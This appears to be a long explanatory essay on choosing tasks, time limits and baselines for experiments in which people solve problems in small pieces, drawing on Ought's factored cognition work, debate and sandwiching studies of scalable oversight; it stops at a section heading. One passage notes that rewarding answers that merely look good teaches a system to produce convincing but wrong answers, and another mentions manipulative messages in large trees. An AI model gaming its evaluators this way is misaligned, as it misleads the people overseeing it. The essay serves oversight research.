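# Choosing test tasks and time limits for experiments in which many people solve one problem in small pieces

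## How a human decomposition experiment works

A human decomposition experiment gives a group of people a question that one person could answer with enough time, and makes them answer it in small pieces. Each participant works on one piece for a few minutes, sees little or nothing of the rest, and writes down a result for somebody else to use. The experimenters compare the group's answer with a solo baseline, which is what one person achieves on the whole task with full access to the material. AI researchers became interested because several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems depend on splitting hard judgements into pieces that a person can handle quickly, and nobody knew how far judgements could be split this way.

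Much of the direct evidence comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran experiments of this kind from 2018 to 2020 under the name "factored cognition". *Factored Cognition*, Ought's introduction to the project, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer questions that require looking up facts, doing some arithmetic and weighing a few considerations, but you could not learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. In the thought experiment, you can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has only 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers arrive immediately.

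In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, a person and 100 copies of that person each think for up to 15 minutes, for a total of a little over 25 hours. If every copy had 100 copies of its own, the total would pass 2,500 hours. Ought wanted to know which problems could be solved this way, and whether any would remain unsolvable however many copies took part.

Real helpers differ from one another, so Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* makes the simplifying assumptions that workers want to help, share the same background knowledge, and each work for about 15 minutes before leaving for good. Under those assumptions, a worker, H, behaves like a function from text to text. H receives a message at a terminal and types a reply before the time runs out. For example, H might judge whether two sentences imply a third, or name one way the first step of a plan could go wrong.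 The research problem is to find a procedure that takes a hard task, calls H up to *n* times, and returns better solutions as *n* grows. Actual participants satisfy none of the three assumptions perfectly, and an experiment can fail for that reason even if splitting the task would otherwise have worked.

### One multiplication, four people

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through a toy example, the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The person who receives it works in a node (Ought calls it a "workspace"), which contains the question, a scratchpad for notes and sub-questions, and a space for an answer. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?", which opens a new node for a second person, and then asks further sub-questions in the same way.

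| Node | What the person reads | What the person does | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 * 5019? | Asks the three questions below, then replies 1761669 | How the others reached their answers |
| Sub-question | What is 300 * 5019? | Replies 1505700 | The number 351 and all other nodes |
| Sub-question | What is 50 * 5019? | Replies 250950 | The number 351 and all other nodes |
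| Sub-question | What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | Replies 1761669 | That the sum completes a multiplication |

The four nodes form a tree two levels deep. The tree would be deeper if the second person found 300 * 5019 too hard and gave 300 * 5000 and 300 * 19 to two more people. Because each person works in isolation, the last person in the table, who adds up the three numbers, couldn't have noticed if somebody had returned 1505800 for the first product, and the final answer would have been wrong. This problem is worse in large trees. If 100 people each get their piece right 99 times out of 100, independently, and the final answer needs every piece, the whole tree is right only about 37% of the time.

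The time limit is hard to apply while the top person waits for sub-answers, which may take real people a long time. Stopping her clock gives her extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. She could write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but that restricts what she can do with them. Ought preferred to replace her. One person works up to the first sub-question, a new person takes over the node when the answer arrives, and so on. Any thoughts the first person didn't write down are lost. Applied strictly, this method requires seven people for the multiplication, four of them in succession at the top node.

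Each node gets a budget, either an amount of time or a number of calls, which the person working on it can divide among its sub-questions. This stops the tree from growing forever. Suppose the person at the top node has 20 calls. She might allow up to five for 300 * 5019, and if that branch uses three, she has 17 left for the rest. The budget differs from the per-node time limit, which caps how long one person may spend on one node. A generous budget with a short time limit produces a large tree in which each person has to hurry.

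Some inputs, such as a novel or a list of a million numbers to sort, are too long for a person to read in 15 minutes. Participants handle these with pointers, which are references to text or data that a person can pass on without reading it. If the first person puts brackets around the numbers and asks for "[300] * [5019]", the next person sees only "#1 * #2". That person can open #2 and read 5019, or ask somebody else whether #1 equals 1 without learning its value. For a book, the first pointer might open to show one sentence and a second pointer to the rest, so a participant who has read only that sentence can still delegate a question about the whole book.

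In Ought's *Patchwork*, an early command-line program for building such trees, a participant can only ask a sub-question, rewrite the scratchpad, unlock a pointer, or reply. Answers to sub-questions arrive locked, so a participant can use the answer to one question in the next without looking at it, much as a programmer passes a variable to a function.

Like a programming language, sub-questions and pointers together can carry out any computation, since each person could perform a single step of a Turing machine while seeing only the current position on its tape. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested a version of this by answering questions about the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) reports that two small worked expressions gave the software enough recorded human steps to evaluate every later expression automatically. So when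 a group fails at a task, the format could still have expressed a solution. The hard part is getting people who each see one piece to find the right procedure and follow it without mistakes within their budget.

### HCH, and why short pieces of work matter for AI

The theoretical ideal behind these trees is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the name in January 2016 in the post *Humans Consulting HCH*, republished as paulfchristiano (2018). In this thought experiment, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he conceded that it had plenty of problems.

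Readers asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh only forwards each question, it never stops and no work gets done. One commenter, Vaniver, described a strategy that should terminate, in which Hugh answers what he can, splits anything too complicated into smaller questions, and combines their answers. Another, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of arrangements, one for each choice of person and amount of time per person. An experiment with 90 seconds per node therefore provides little direct evidence about an ideal with a day per node.

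Christiano was asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person. He guessed that it could do something like start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, provided people could use pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and would take about three million years of work, so testing the guess with volunteers is impractical.

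These experiments interest AI researchers because they produce data that machine learning can use. When a person reads a short message and takes one explicit step, a machine can imitate that step and another person can check it, whereas months of private thought leave no record to learn from. Ought compared this approach with two more direct ways of training a system on hard questions. Training on finished solutions limits the data to the quality that people can already reach. Rewarding solutions that look good to a person teaches the system to produce solutions that look good but may not be.

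In Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a person works one step at a time and can call on a fast AI assistant during each step. Developers train the assistant to imitate the slower combination of person and assistant. The person then works with the improved assistant, which gives developers a better combination to imitate, and the cycle repeats. The method can reach high ability only if long reasoning breaks down into short steps that need little context. Experiments with people can help test that assumption before the AI is built.

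Language models have since replaced people in trees of this kind. Ought's *Amplification*, a tutorial for programmers, shows how to have a model pose sub-questions, answer them and use the answers as advice on the original question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* used the same method to make a model's stated reasoning reflect more accurately how it reached its answer. Both works concern models, though, and people with a few minutes each may have different difficulties.

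### Trees of questions and chains of notes

A group can also work in a line. The first person receives the problem, works until the time is up, and leaves notes; the second receives the problem with the notes, and carries on. In Ought's notation, with *x* for the problem and three calls to H, this is

*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The innermost call comes first and starts from a blank page, and each person can see from the numbers how many others will follow. In a tree, H can instead call further instances of H on new questions, up to a limit of *n* calls in all; without that limit, the tree would be HCH.

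Ought built two apps, Mosaic for trees and Relay for chains. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people met online for an hour at a time to use Mosaic. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds per node. In Relay, each participant had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before the next took over. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the chains solved 4 out of 40.

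Chains and trees both limit each person's time, but they test different things. Everyone in a chain can read the original problem, so a chain mainly tests whether written notes can replace one person's memory. The notes have to be short enough to read in the time allowed and still leave some minutes for progress. A tree also requires someone to state part of the problem so that a stranger can solve it without seeing the rest. In practice the two can mix. If a new person takes over a node each time a sub-answer arrives, as Ought suggested, that node becomes a small chain.

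One person can also play all the parts in a tree, as in Ought's first informal trials of Mosaic. This is cheap, but the player cannot forget what the other nodes contained. Ought's July *Progress update* (2018) proposed comparing about five truly isolated people with a single person doing the whole breakdown. Adding the ordinary solo baseline would separate the loss from splitting the problem from the loss from isolation, which are easy to confuse. The loss from splitting is the gap between a person thinking freely and the same person working through explicit sub-questions. The loss from isolation is any further loss when strangers fill the nodes.

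### Producing answers and judging them

In all these cases the group produces an answer. Ought calls this factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, where the group splits up the work of judging answers that others have produced. In Ought's grammar example, a participant in factored generation is asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and lists them. In factored evaluation, the participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that question.

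Evaluating answers can also produce a tree. In Ought's version, two experts who have read a whole music review answer a question about it, one honestly and the other trying to mislead. A judge, who may read only 650 characters, chooses between their answers and may first ask up to six follow-up questions. Both experts answer each follow-up question, and a different judge, in a new node, decides which answer to believe. A branch ends when a judge can choose without asking more questions.

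Ought had several reasons for switching from factored generation to factored evaluation. If experts or AI systems can already give good answers, a crowd gains little by reconstructing them from scratch. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation had also turned out to need extremely large trees for any task of interest, though evaluation trees proved large too. Finally, a recorded solution gives a machine something to imitate but no measure of how bad a given departure from it would be, while a verdict between two answers provides training data on which is better.

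Beth Barnes, speaking on the podcast AXRP (2021), described a related method called debate in terms of the same tree. Two AI models argue down a single path until they reach a claim that a person can check, and that path is used to test the whole tree. This takes much less work than checking every branch, provided the path leads to the flaw. A correct answer is weaker evidence when people evaluate answers instead of generating them, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while guessing rarely produces the right answer to a hard question.

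### What the experimenter has to choose

Firms and crowd-work platforms also divide work. In a firm, people usually know what they are making, talk to each other and learn over months. On a crowd-work platform, each job takes a few minutes, and a client who understands the whole task typically splits it up beforehand. A decomposition experiment has no such overseer. The people who decide how to split a question work under the same limits as everybody else, and no participant needs to know the overall problem. The person at the top reads the question but has only minutes to work on it and may never open the material it refers to.

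Participants may still bring general skill, and Ought came to prefer a fairly stable group who could get better at splitting questions from one session to the next. But participants must not bring knowledge of other parts of the same tree. Such knowledge is called contamination, and it lets a group succeed for reasons unrelated to decomposition.

The experimenter has to choose a task, a limit on each person's time or reading, and a number of participants, and each choice constrains the others. At 90 seconds per node, one participant can complete 40 nodes in an hour. Ten participants sharing a handful of trees will soon be given pieces of questions they have already seen. Avoiding this takes more people or more questions, and a task hard enough to be worth splitting will also need more nodes.

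## What makes a test task informative

How much we can learn about decomposition from an experiment depends heavily on the task, because a group can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to dividing up the work. Someone may already know the answer, or the question may be easy enough for one person to answer in a few minutes. A group can also fail because its members lack the skill or run out of time, even though splitting the question would otherwise have worked.

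### Ought's five tasks

In Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving*, the aim was to find tasks that would provide evidence about much harder ones if a group solved them using only short pieces of work. Ought set four requirements:

1. Each task exercises at least one essential capability.
2. A group that succeeds at all the tasks can probably solve much more complex ones, given a large enough budget of calls to people.
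3. No task is more complex than necessary. If another task tests the same thing with fewer calls, experimenters should use that one.
4. Each task is rich enough for the quality of the solutions to change in interesting ways as the budget grows.

A small task can leave too little room for improvement. Multiplying 351 by 5019 takes only four nodes, and adding more nodes can't improve on a correct answer.

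Ought named five essential capabilities. A group must be able to reason with more outside knowledge than any one participant can handle. It must reason in small, explicit steps about things people normally judge all at once, and use concepts nobody could learn in the time available. It must interact with the outside world, such as by running calculations or holding conversations, where each message changes the situation. Finally, it must reason about how to approach a problem as well as about the problem itself.

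Ought expected each of its five proposed tasks to use all of these capabilities to some extent, but matched each task to the one it should stress most. For each task, the table adds a shortcut that would let a group succeed without that capability.

| Task | Ought's example | Capability it should stress | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about books | "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?" | Reasoning with a large body of outside knowledge | A participant already knows the story |
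| Fact checking | "Is it true that [proposition]?" | Reasoning in small, explicit steps | One web search finds the verdict |
| Early maths textbook exercises | "Show that there are no wffs of length 6." | Using concepts that no participant can learn in time | A participant has studied logic |
| Cost-benefit analysis | "Which airbnb should I stay at?" | Interacting with a changing world, in this case the person asking | One flat is better in every respect |
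| Prioritizing to-dos | "What should I work on next?" | Reasoning about how to think | One item is due today |

For the last two tasks, the group needs a way to ask the requester follow-up questions, because only the requester knows what they can afford or which deadlines matter.

### From five tasks to much harder ones

Ought did not spell out why success on these five tasks would make success on much harder tasks likely. The argument seems to need four premises:

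- Much harder tasks require these five capabilities and no others.
- A group that solves a task has used the capability that the task should stress.
- Capabilities that work on small problems also work, and work together, on large ones.
- A larger budget pays for more of the same work without causing new kinds of failure.

The list of capabilities is probably incomplete, since Ought said only that the essential capabilities "include" these five. Reliability is an obvious candidate for a sixth. Because small error rates add up in large trees, Ought wanted methods to become more reliable as they become more capable. A group could show all five capabilities in a tree of 30 nodes and still make mistakes too often to succeed in a tree of 30,000.

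Solving a task also does not prove that the group used the intended capability. The logic exercise is an example. A "wff" is a well-formed formula, a string of symbols that follows the grammar of a logical language. In one common textbook grammar, a single letter is a formula of length 1. Negating a formula adds three symbols (the negation sign and a pair of brackets), and joining two formulas also adds three (a connective and a pair of brackets). The shortest compound formula therefore has length 4, so no formula has length 2 or 3. A formula of length 6 would have to be either the negation of a formula of length 3 or a combination of formulas of lengths 1 and 2, so none exists.

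Ought imagined its typical worker as a computer science graduate with 15 minutes to spare. Such a person could probably find this proof alone, without needing any concept that takes longer than that to learn, so a group's success on it is hard to interpret. Failures are hard to interpret too. If every task uses all five capabilities to some extent, a failure on the book question doesn't show which of them the group lacked.

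The premise about moving from small problems to large ones has the least support. An exercise from the first chapter of a textbook depends on definitions that fit on a page, which a participant can copy into a sub-question, but an exercise from the tenth chapter may depend on habits that a student builds over weeks of earlier exercises. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that short pieces of work can't solve every problem at every level of quality. If they could, nothing people do would require years of learning. Measuring quality at several budgets helps a little. If answers keep improving from 10 nodes to 30 to 100, further improvement becomes more plausible, although the curve could flatten just beyond the largest tree tried.

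Even if a group solved every task Ought could think of, Ought did not expect to be confident that the method was universal, because new kinds of failure might appear at very large budgets. Its example was a "security failure" of the human worker, such as a message that manipulates whoever reads it. If one message in 100,000 had this effect, a tree with 50 messages would almost never contain one, while a tree with ten million would contain about a hundred. Ought also worried that a large tree could go wrong even if nothing anyone did looked like a mistake from inside a single node.

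If a group solved all five tasks without shortcuts, that would refute, for example, the claim that short pieces of work can't handle unfamiliar concepts at all. It would be much weaker evidence about trees thousands of times larger.

### The useful range of difficulty

A task is usefully difficult if one person can solve it with enough time, but not within the limits of a single node. If the task is easier than this, the person at the top can answer the question directly, so success doesn't require decomposition. If it is harder, there is no solo baseline to match, and a failure may only mean that the question was too hard for these people however the work was arranged.

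The useful range depends on the participants and the node limits. Ought reports that the SAT reading questions in its Mosaic experiments took one person 5 to 10 minutes. At 90 seconds per node, that is about three to seven nodes, near the bottom of the useful range. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* puts the solo time for Relay's programming puzzles at 20 to 90 minutes, or two to nine of the ten-minute turns. But participants varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles even without splitting them up. For those people the puzzles were above the range, and Ought noted that this made it harder to attribute the failures to decomposition. Testing each participant alone on similar puzzles beforehand would have helped.

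The task also has to be small enough for the whole tree to fit into the time participants can give. The SAT questions took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, but the sessions lasted only one hour. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Ought's remedy was to add oracles, participants with full information and no limits, who directly answer the sub-questions that would provide the least evidence about decomposition. This leaves more time for the difficult branches. But somebody has to judge in advance which sub-questions the group could have handled, and if that judgement is wrong, the oracle does some of the work the experiment was supposed to test.

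Experimenters can also make a task too easy by splitting it themselves. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) reports that problems from standard problem-solving tests became "trivially easy" when psychologists presented them already divided into their parts. The psychologists concluded that such tests measure the ability to organise a problem into separate parts that are easy to solve. If the same holds for harder questions, finding the split is a large part of the work. An experiment in which the organisers supply the split would then provide little evidence about whether participants with a few minutes each could have found it.

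Researchers who study the supervision of AI use a similar range, in a design called sandwiching. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) chose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided people and the AI models of the time fail. Experimenters then see how close non-specialists with help can get to the specialists' performance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. It measures the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision.

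A sandwiching task can be one that people fail because they lack specialist knowledge. In a decomposition experiment, that would make the result hard to interpret, since a group of laypeople may lack the knowledge however much time they have. One of the two tests Bowman and colleagues used avoids this problem. It consists of questions about long passages with a limit on reading time, so a person who fails mainly needs longer to read.

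### What to compare the group with

Even a task in the useful range needs several comparisons. Suppose an experimenter asks four-option multiple-choice questions about a long document, and each tree has twelve five-minute nodes. The results below are invented.

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People who see the question and the options but no evidence | 30% |
| One person with the time and text of one node | 40% |
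| Twelve people with five minutes each, who work alone and then vote | 55% |
| The group, using a tree of twelve nodes | 60% |
| One person with the whole document and one hour | 85% |

The group does twice as well as people who guess. It also beats one person with a single node's limits, so the questions are not too easy. Twelve people who never exchange a sub-question come within five percentage points of the group, so most of the improvement comes from having twelve attempts at each question, and very little from splitting it. Working in pieces lowers the group's score by 25 points compared with the solo reader.

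An experimenter who left out the twelve independent people would probably credit decomposition with the whole improvement. The choice of baseline also matters in research on ordinary teamwork. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people work on 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six, and compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 tasks, but beat the best individual on only 5. These groups could interact freely, unlike people in isolated nodes, so the numbers don't carry over to decomposition, but decomposition experiments face the same problem of choosing a baseline.

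Measuring how well people guess takes little effort and can prevent embarrassing mistakes. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), some participants judged, without seeing any evidence, whether claims about film reviews were true. They were correct on 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance, so the wording probably didn't reveal which claims were true.

The conditions must also let people read the same amount of text. In the same experiment, some judges of longer arguments saw up to 600 characters, while judges of shorter arguments saw up to 400. If the longer arguments had clearly produced better verdicts, the extra text could have been the reason. Ought found little difference between the longer and shorter arguments.

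A solo condition requires more participants, because somebody who has worked on a question alone can't then take a node in a tree for the same question. Estimating how long one person would take requires fewer people, but it is weaker evidence. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous solo comparison for Relay, so they concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient than people working alone.

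### How far one result should change your mind

Many results from these experiments should barely change anyone's opinion, as a small calculation shows. Here, "decomposition works" means that large trees of short pieces can match one person with plenty of time on the kinds of question that matter. Suppose you start by giving this claim a probability of 0.5.

An experimenter now gives a group an easy task. You expect the group to succeed with probability 0.9 if decomposition works and 0.8 if it doesn't, since people can often manage an easy task anyway. The group succeeds. By Bayes' rule, your new probability is

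(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Another experimenter chooses a very hard task and gives a group of beginners one hour. You expect them to fail with probability 0.85 if decomposition works and 0.99 if it doesn't. They fail, and starting again from even odds, your new probability is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.46.

The table compares both with a third, better-chosen task. All the numbers are invented.

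| Task | Chance of success if decomposition works | Chance of success if it doesn't | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Very hard, with little time | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Better chosen | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Success on the very hard task would be strong evidence, but if you start from even odds, you should expect it only 8% of the time. You should expect success on the easy task 85% of the time, but you would learn little from it. Only the better-chosen task is likely to change your mind whether the group succeeds or fails.

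Ten successes on the easy task would raise the probability to 0.76 if they were independent. But ten questions of the same kind probably share the same shortcut, so the later successes would add very little to the first.

The comparisons in the previous section make a success more informative by lowering the chance that a group succeeds for reasons unrelated to decomposition. If the group has to beat twelve independent people, for example, questions that a vote would have answered no longer count. Practice and longer sessions make failures more informative, because they make success more likely if decomposition works. After Relay, its organiser couldn't say whether the groups had failed because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else, and thought there was not much to conclude about the larger scientific question. Ought likewise described its experiments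 in 2018 as exploratory and meant to improve its methods, not as substantial evidence for or against decomposition.

People who disagree about decomposition can always find another example for their side. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, called this an "endless and uninteresting game" and was more interested in how researchers should update on results, including what preregistration might look like. Before the experiment, both sides could write down how likely they think success is if decomposition works and how likely if it doesn't. Researchers can also fix their scoring rules in advance. In the film-review experiment, Ought chose how to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and recommended defining more of the experiment beforehand next time.

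### Right answers and what they cost

All these comparisons are much easier if the experimenter knows the right answer, because scoring is then quick and the same standard applies to every condition. Otherwise, the experimenter has to find somebody to judge the group's work, and that judge may prefer a plausible mistake. Ought observed that for complex tasks, a person can't look at two proposed solutions and decide which is better.

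In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) list nine criteria for choosing tasks for debate experiments in which people play the AI debaters. The first is that the answers are known, and the second is that false answers are plausible. They describe these two as essentially "not too hard" and "not too easy". Among other things, they also want some facts that the judge can check, a large supply of questions, and ideally some resemblance to the real problems people might one day use AI to solve.

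Artificial tasks satisfy most of these criteria. In a prototype by Irving and Askell, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each debater. The answer is certain and photographs are plentiful. The honest debater won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell were wary of the result because tactics that expose a human liar might not expose an AI. For example, a judge could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to invent them fast enough.

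For realistic tasks, the answer counted as correct is often somebody's opinion. In the film-review experiment, experts read each review and wrote claims that they were at least 90% sure were true or false. Under one scoring rule, the judges got 21 of 49 claims wrong. Ought looked into these errors and found that the truth of the claim was itself doubtful in 8 of them, so the judges may have made fewer mistakes than their score suggests.

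A more serious problem is that tasks with easily checked answers may also be unusually easy to split. Hu and colleagues rated their tasks on 24 features and found that having a demonstrably correct answer best predicted where groups would outperform individuals. Groups also had a larger advantage on tasks with separate subtasks, and a smaller one where people couldn't be sure whether a solution would work. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words and poorly at moral reasoning. The researchers did not vary these features independently, so the pattern doesn't prove that checkable answers cause the advantage.

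An experimenter who picks tasks because they are easy to score may overestimate how well decomposition would work on other tasks, because mistakes in the chosen tasks may also be easier for participants to catch. If people can check a finished answer, they can often check its parts too. A participant who is told that 50 times 5019 is 250950 can verify it in a minute, but if a stranger tells her that a reviewer's tone is "mostly admiring", she has to trust the report or read the review.

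A problem whose answer is easy to check can still be hard to solve in small pieces. Project Euler checks every answer automatically, but the Relay groups solved few of its problems.

The film-review experiment had a related bias, because the same expert wrote each claim and the argument about it, and was told to choose claims that suited a small tree. Ought recommended choosing the claims separately in future experiments. Using several kinds of task would also help. Hu and colleagues warned that general conclusions about groups are "likely brittle" when they depend on a single task.

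Of Ought's five tasks, maths exercises and many fact checks have answers that an experimenter can look up. Choosing a flat and choosing a next to-do don't, and Ought matched these tasks to interacting with a changing world and reasoning about how to think. An experimenter who keeps only the tasks that are easy to score will lose the ones meant to stress these two of the five capabilities. The experimenter could keep them by, for example, having the person who asked spend a whole afternoon comparing the flats, then checking whether the group picks the same one. This takes longer than looking up an answer and gives a less certain standard, since the same person might choose differently a week later.

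## Questions about long texts

A question about a long text is much easier to score than a choice of flat, because someone can read the whole text and settle the answer. The experimenter keeps the text from the judges. Anyone who reads English can become an expert on a short story in half an hour, while expertise in physics takes years of training. This is largely why reading became the usual test for both factored evaluation and debate.

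Fiction works particularly well for these questions because judges can't know the answer from elsewhere. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories and asked each judge at the start how likely each of two answers was to be correct. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial estimates were between 45% and 55%.

Software can also check quotations against the text, so a dishonest expert can pick a misleading sentence but can't invent one. A dispute about the story can therefore end at words that both experts have to accept, which is usually not possible in a dispute about whether a policy will work.

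The gap in knowledge is artificial, though, because a judge who can't see a story would understand it if given the text. People who supervise a more capable AI system might have all the material and still not follow it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes simulating this second kind of gap as the core difficulty in designing such studies.

Some experimenters limit reading time instead of hiding the text, but this only works on people who can't skim well. Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants five minutes. Without help, four of the five participants on this task got 49% of the questions right, but the fifth got 89%, better than the AI model that was supposed to assist. The researchers left that person out of the results.

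### Evidence in one passage or spread through the text

How well a reading question can be split depends on where its evidence lies in the text. If a review gives the month of an album's release, the honest expert can settle the dispute by quoting the sentence, so the only work is finding it. A question such as whether the reviewer prefers this album to the band's last one may need quotations from three different paragraphs, but each can go to a separate person, and somebody else can combine the results. Questions about tone are harder to split, because a reviewer can convey mild disappointment over two pages without expressing it in any one sentence.

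Sometimes the decisive fact is that the text never mentions something. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two writers argue about what an alien ship wants. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's references to its "masters" and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This reply is strong, but no quotation can prove it, so a judge has to search the whole story or take the writer's word.

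Experimenters can choose questions whose evidence is scattered through the text. Michael and colleagues kept a question only if most people got it wrong after 45 seconds with the story, every reader without a time limit got it right, and those readers marked it as needing more than one or two sentences of context. This removes questions that a simple search could answer. It probably also removes some questions whose evidence is so diffuse that careful readers disagree about the answer.

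### Ought's album-review game

Ought's 2019 factored-evaluation game used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The top question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The game had honest and malicious experts, and its judges were limited to 650 characters and six questions. Nobody could lie about a quotation or its location in the review.

A malicious expert might answer that the reviewer found the album dull, and quote the words "an hour of polite background music". The review does contain those words, but they describe the band's previous record. The judge asks which record the sentence is about, and the experts disagree. A second judge, who knows nothing of the original dispute, asks to see the preceding sentence. If it names the earlier record, the honest expert wins this branch, and the first judge has a reason to distrust the other expert.

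Ought did not show that the game worked reliably. Its standard required judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. It published no win rate, and some trees never produced a result to count (one ran for more than two months).

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, received feedback and tried to win. Participants did invent tactics, but many of these suited only album reviews or the particular rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies in a concentrated way. Among the ideas it collected were:

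- splitting each expert's answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each one
- asking the experts which parts of each answer were likely to mislead
- asking both experts what procedure the judge should follow, and then following it
- having both experts write out a complete argument in a fixed format at the start, so that judges only had to check it.

Ought considered none of these sufficient. The disappointing result is hard to interpret because judges had to invent useful questions, evaluate the replies and finish a large tree, and failing at any one of these would have ruined the game. The next experiment tested evaluation on its own.

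### Film reviews, one step at a time

William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought published the film-review experiment in January 2020. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a claim tree, which supports the top claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert read the same review and added rebuttals, quotations chosen to undermine each step.

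Ought's depth-0 trees contained only the top claim. Depth-1 trees also included at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. Depth-2 trees had subclaims between the top claim and the quotations. Each judge saw one step and rated its likelihood from 0% to 100%. Some judges rated how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, and others how likely the top claim was if all its subclaims were true.

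Judges couldn't ask questions, so every tree was certain to finish. But the experts, who had read the whole review, now did all the splitting, so the experiment tested only whether people can judge an argument in pieces.

The analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments, of which 1,552 concerned the depth-2 trees. Those trees had 207 steps, or 4.2 per tree, and at least four people rated each step. Ought combined the ratings for each step by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four judges rate a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that.

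A tree passed only if every step in it passed. This rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary. It also reflects Ought's priorities, since approving a false claim seemed worse than rejecting a true one.

| Depth | True claims approved | True claims rejected | False claims approved | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
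| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of approved claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges approved, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The counts add up to 51 trees each for depths 0 and 1 and to 49 for depth 2, although Ought wrote that it had restricted the analysis to 49. The rows therefore don't cover exactly the same claims, but the two extra trees make little difference.

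A bigger problem is that Ought fitted the percentile and threshold afterwards, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall among settings with precision above 80%. The search required high precision, so we can't treat the 0.91 as a discovery. Such a search can find high precision even when judges have no evidence, as they did at depth 0. Precision in that first row is perfect because some setting happened to approve just two claims, both true.

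For depth 2, the search selected the first percentile and a threshold of 23%. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 ratings, so the first percentile was practically the lowest rating, and a single sceptical judge could usually make a claim fail. That explains why so few false claims passed and why more than half of the true ones failed.

Other settings gave worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, hardly better than the 0.51 from rejecting every claim.

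The result would have been fairly strong if Ought had fixed the depth-2 setting in advance, since 11 claims drawn at random from the 49 would include ten or more true ones about once in 560 tries. But a search through many settings will turn up some that do well by chance, so this calculation overstates the evidence.

Some other evidence depends less on the search. Ought looked for trees with at least one step whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25%, and found nine among the 25 false claims and one among the 24 true claims. Judges who saw a single step could evidently spot some bad arguments. But they disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most steps above 50%, even those supporting false claims.

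The results for depths 1 and 2 were too close to tell apart, so none of this shows that a deeper tree helps. Most of the improvement over guessing came from showing people short quotations, which requires hardly any decomposition.

### The "high-school activists" and other mistakes

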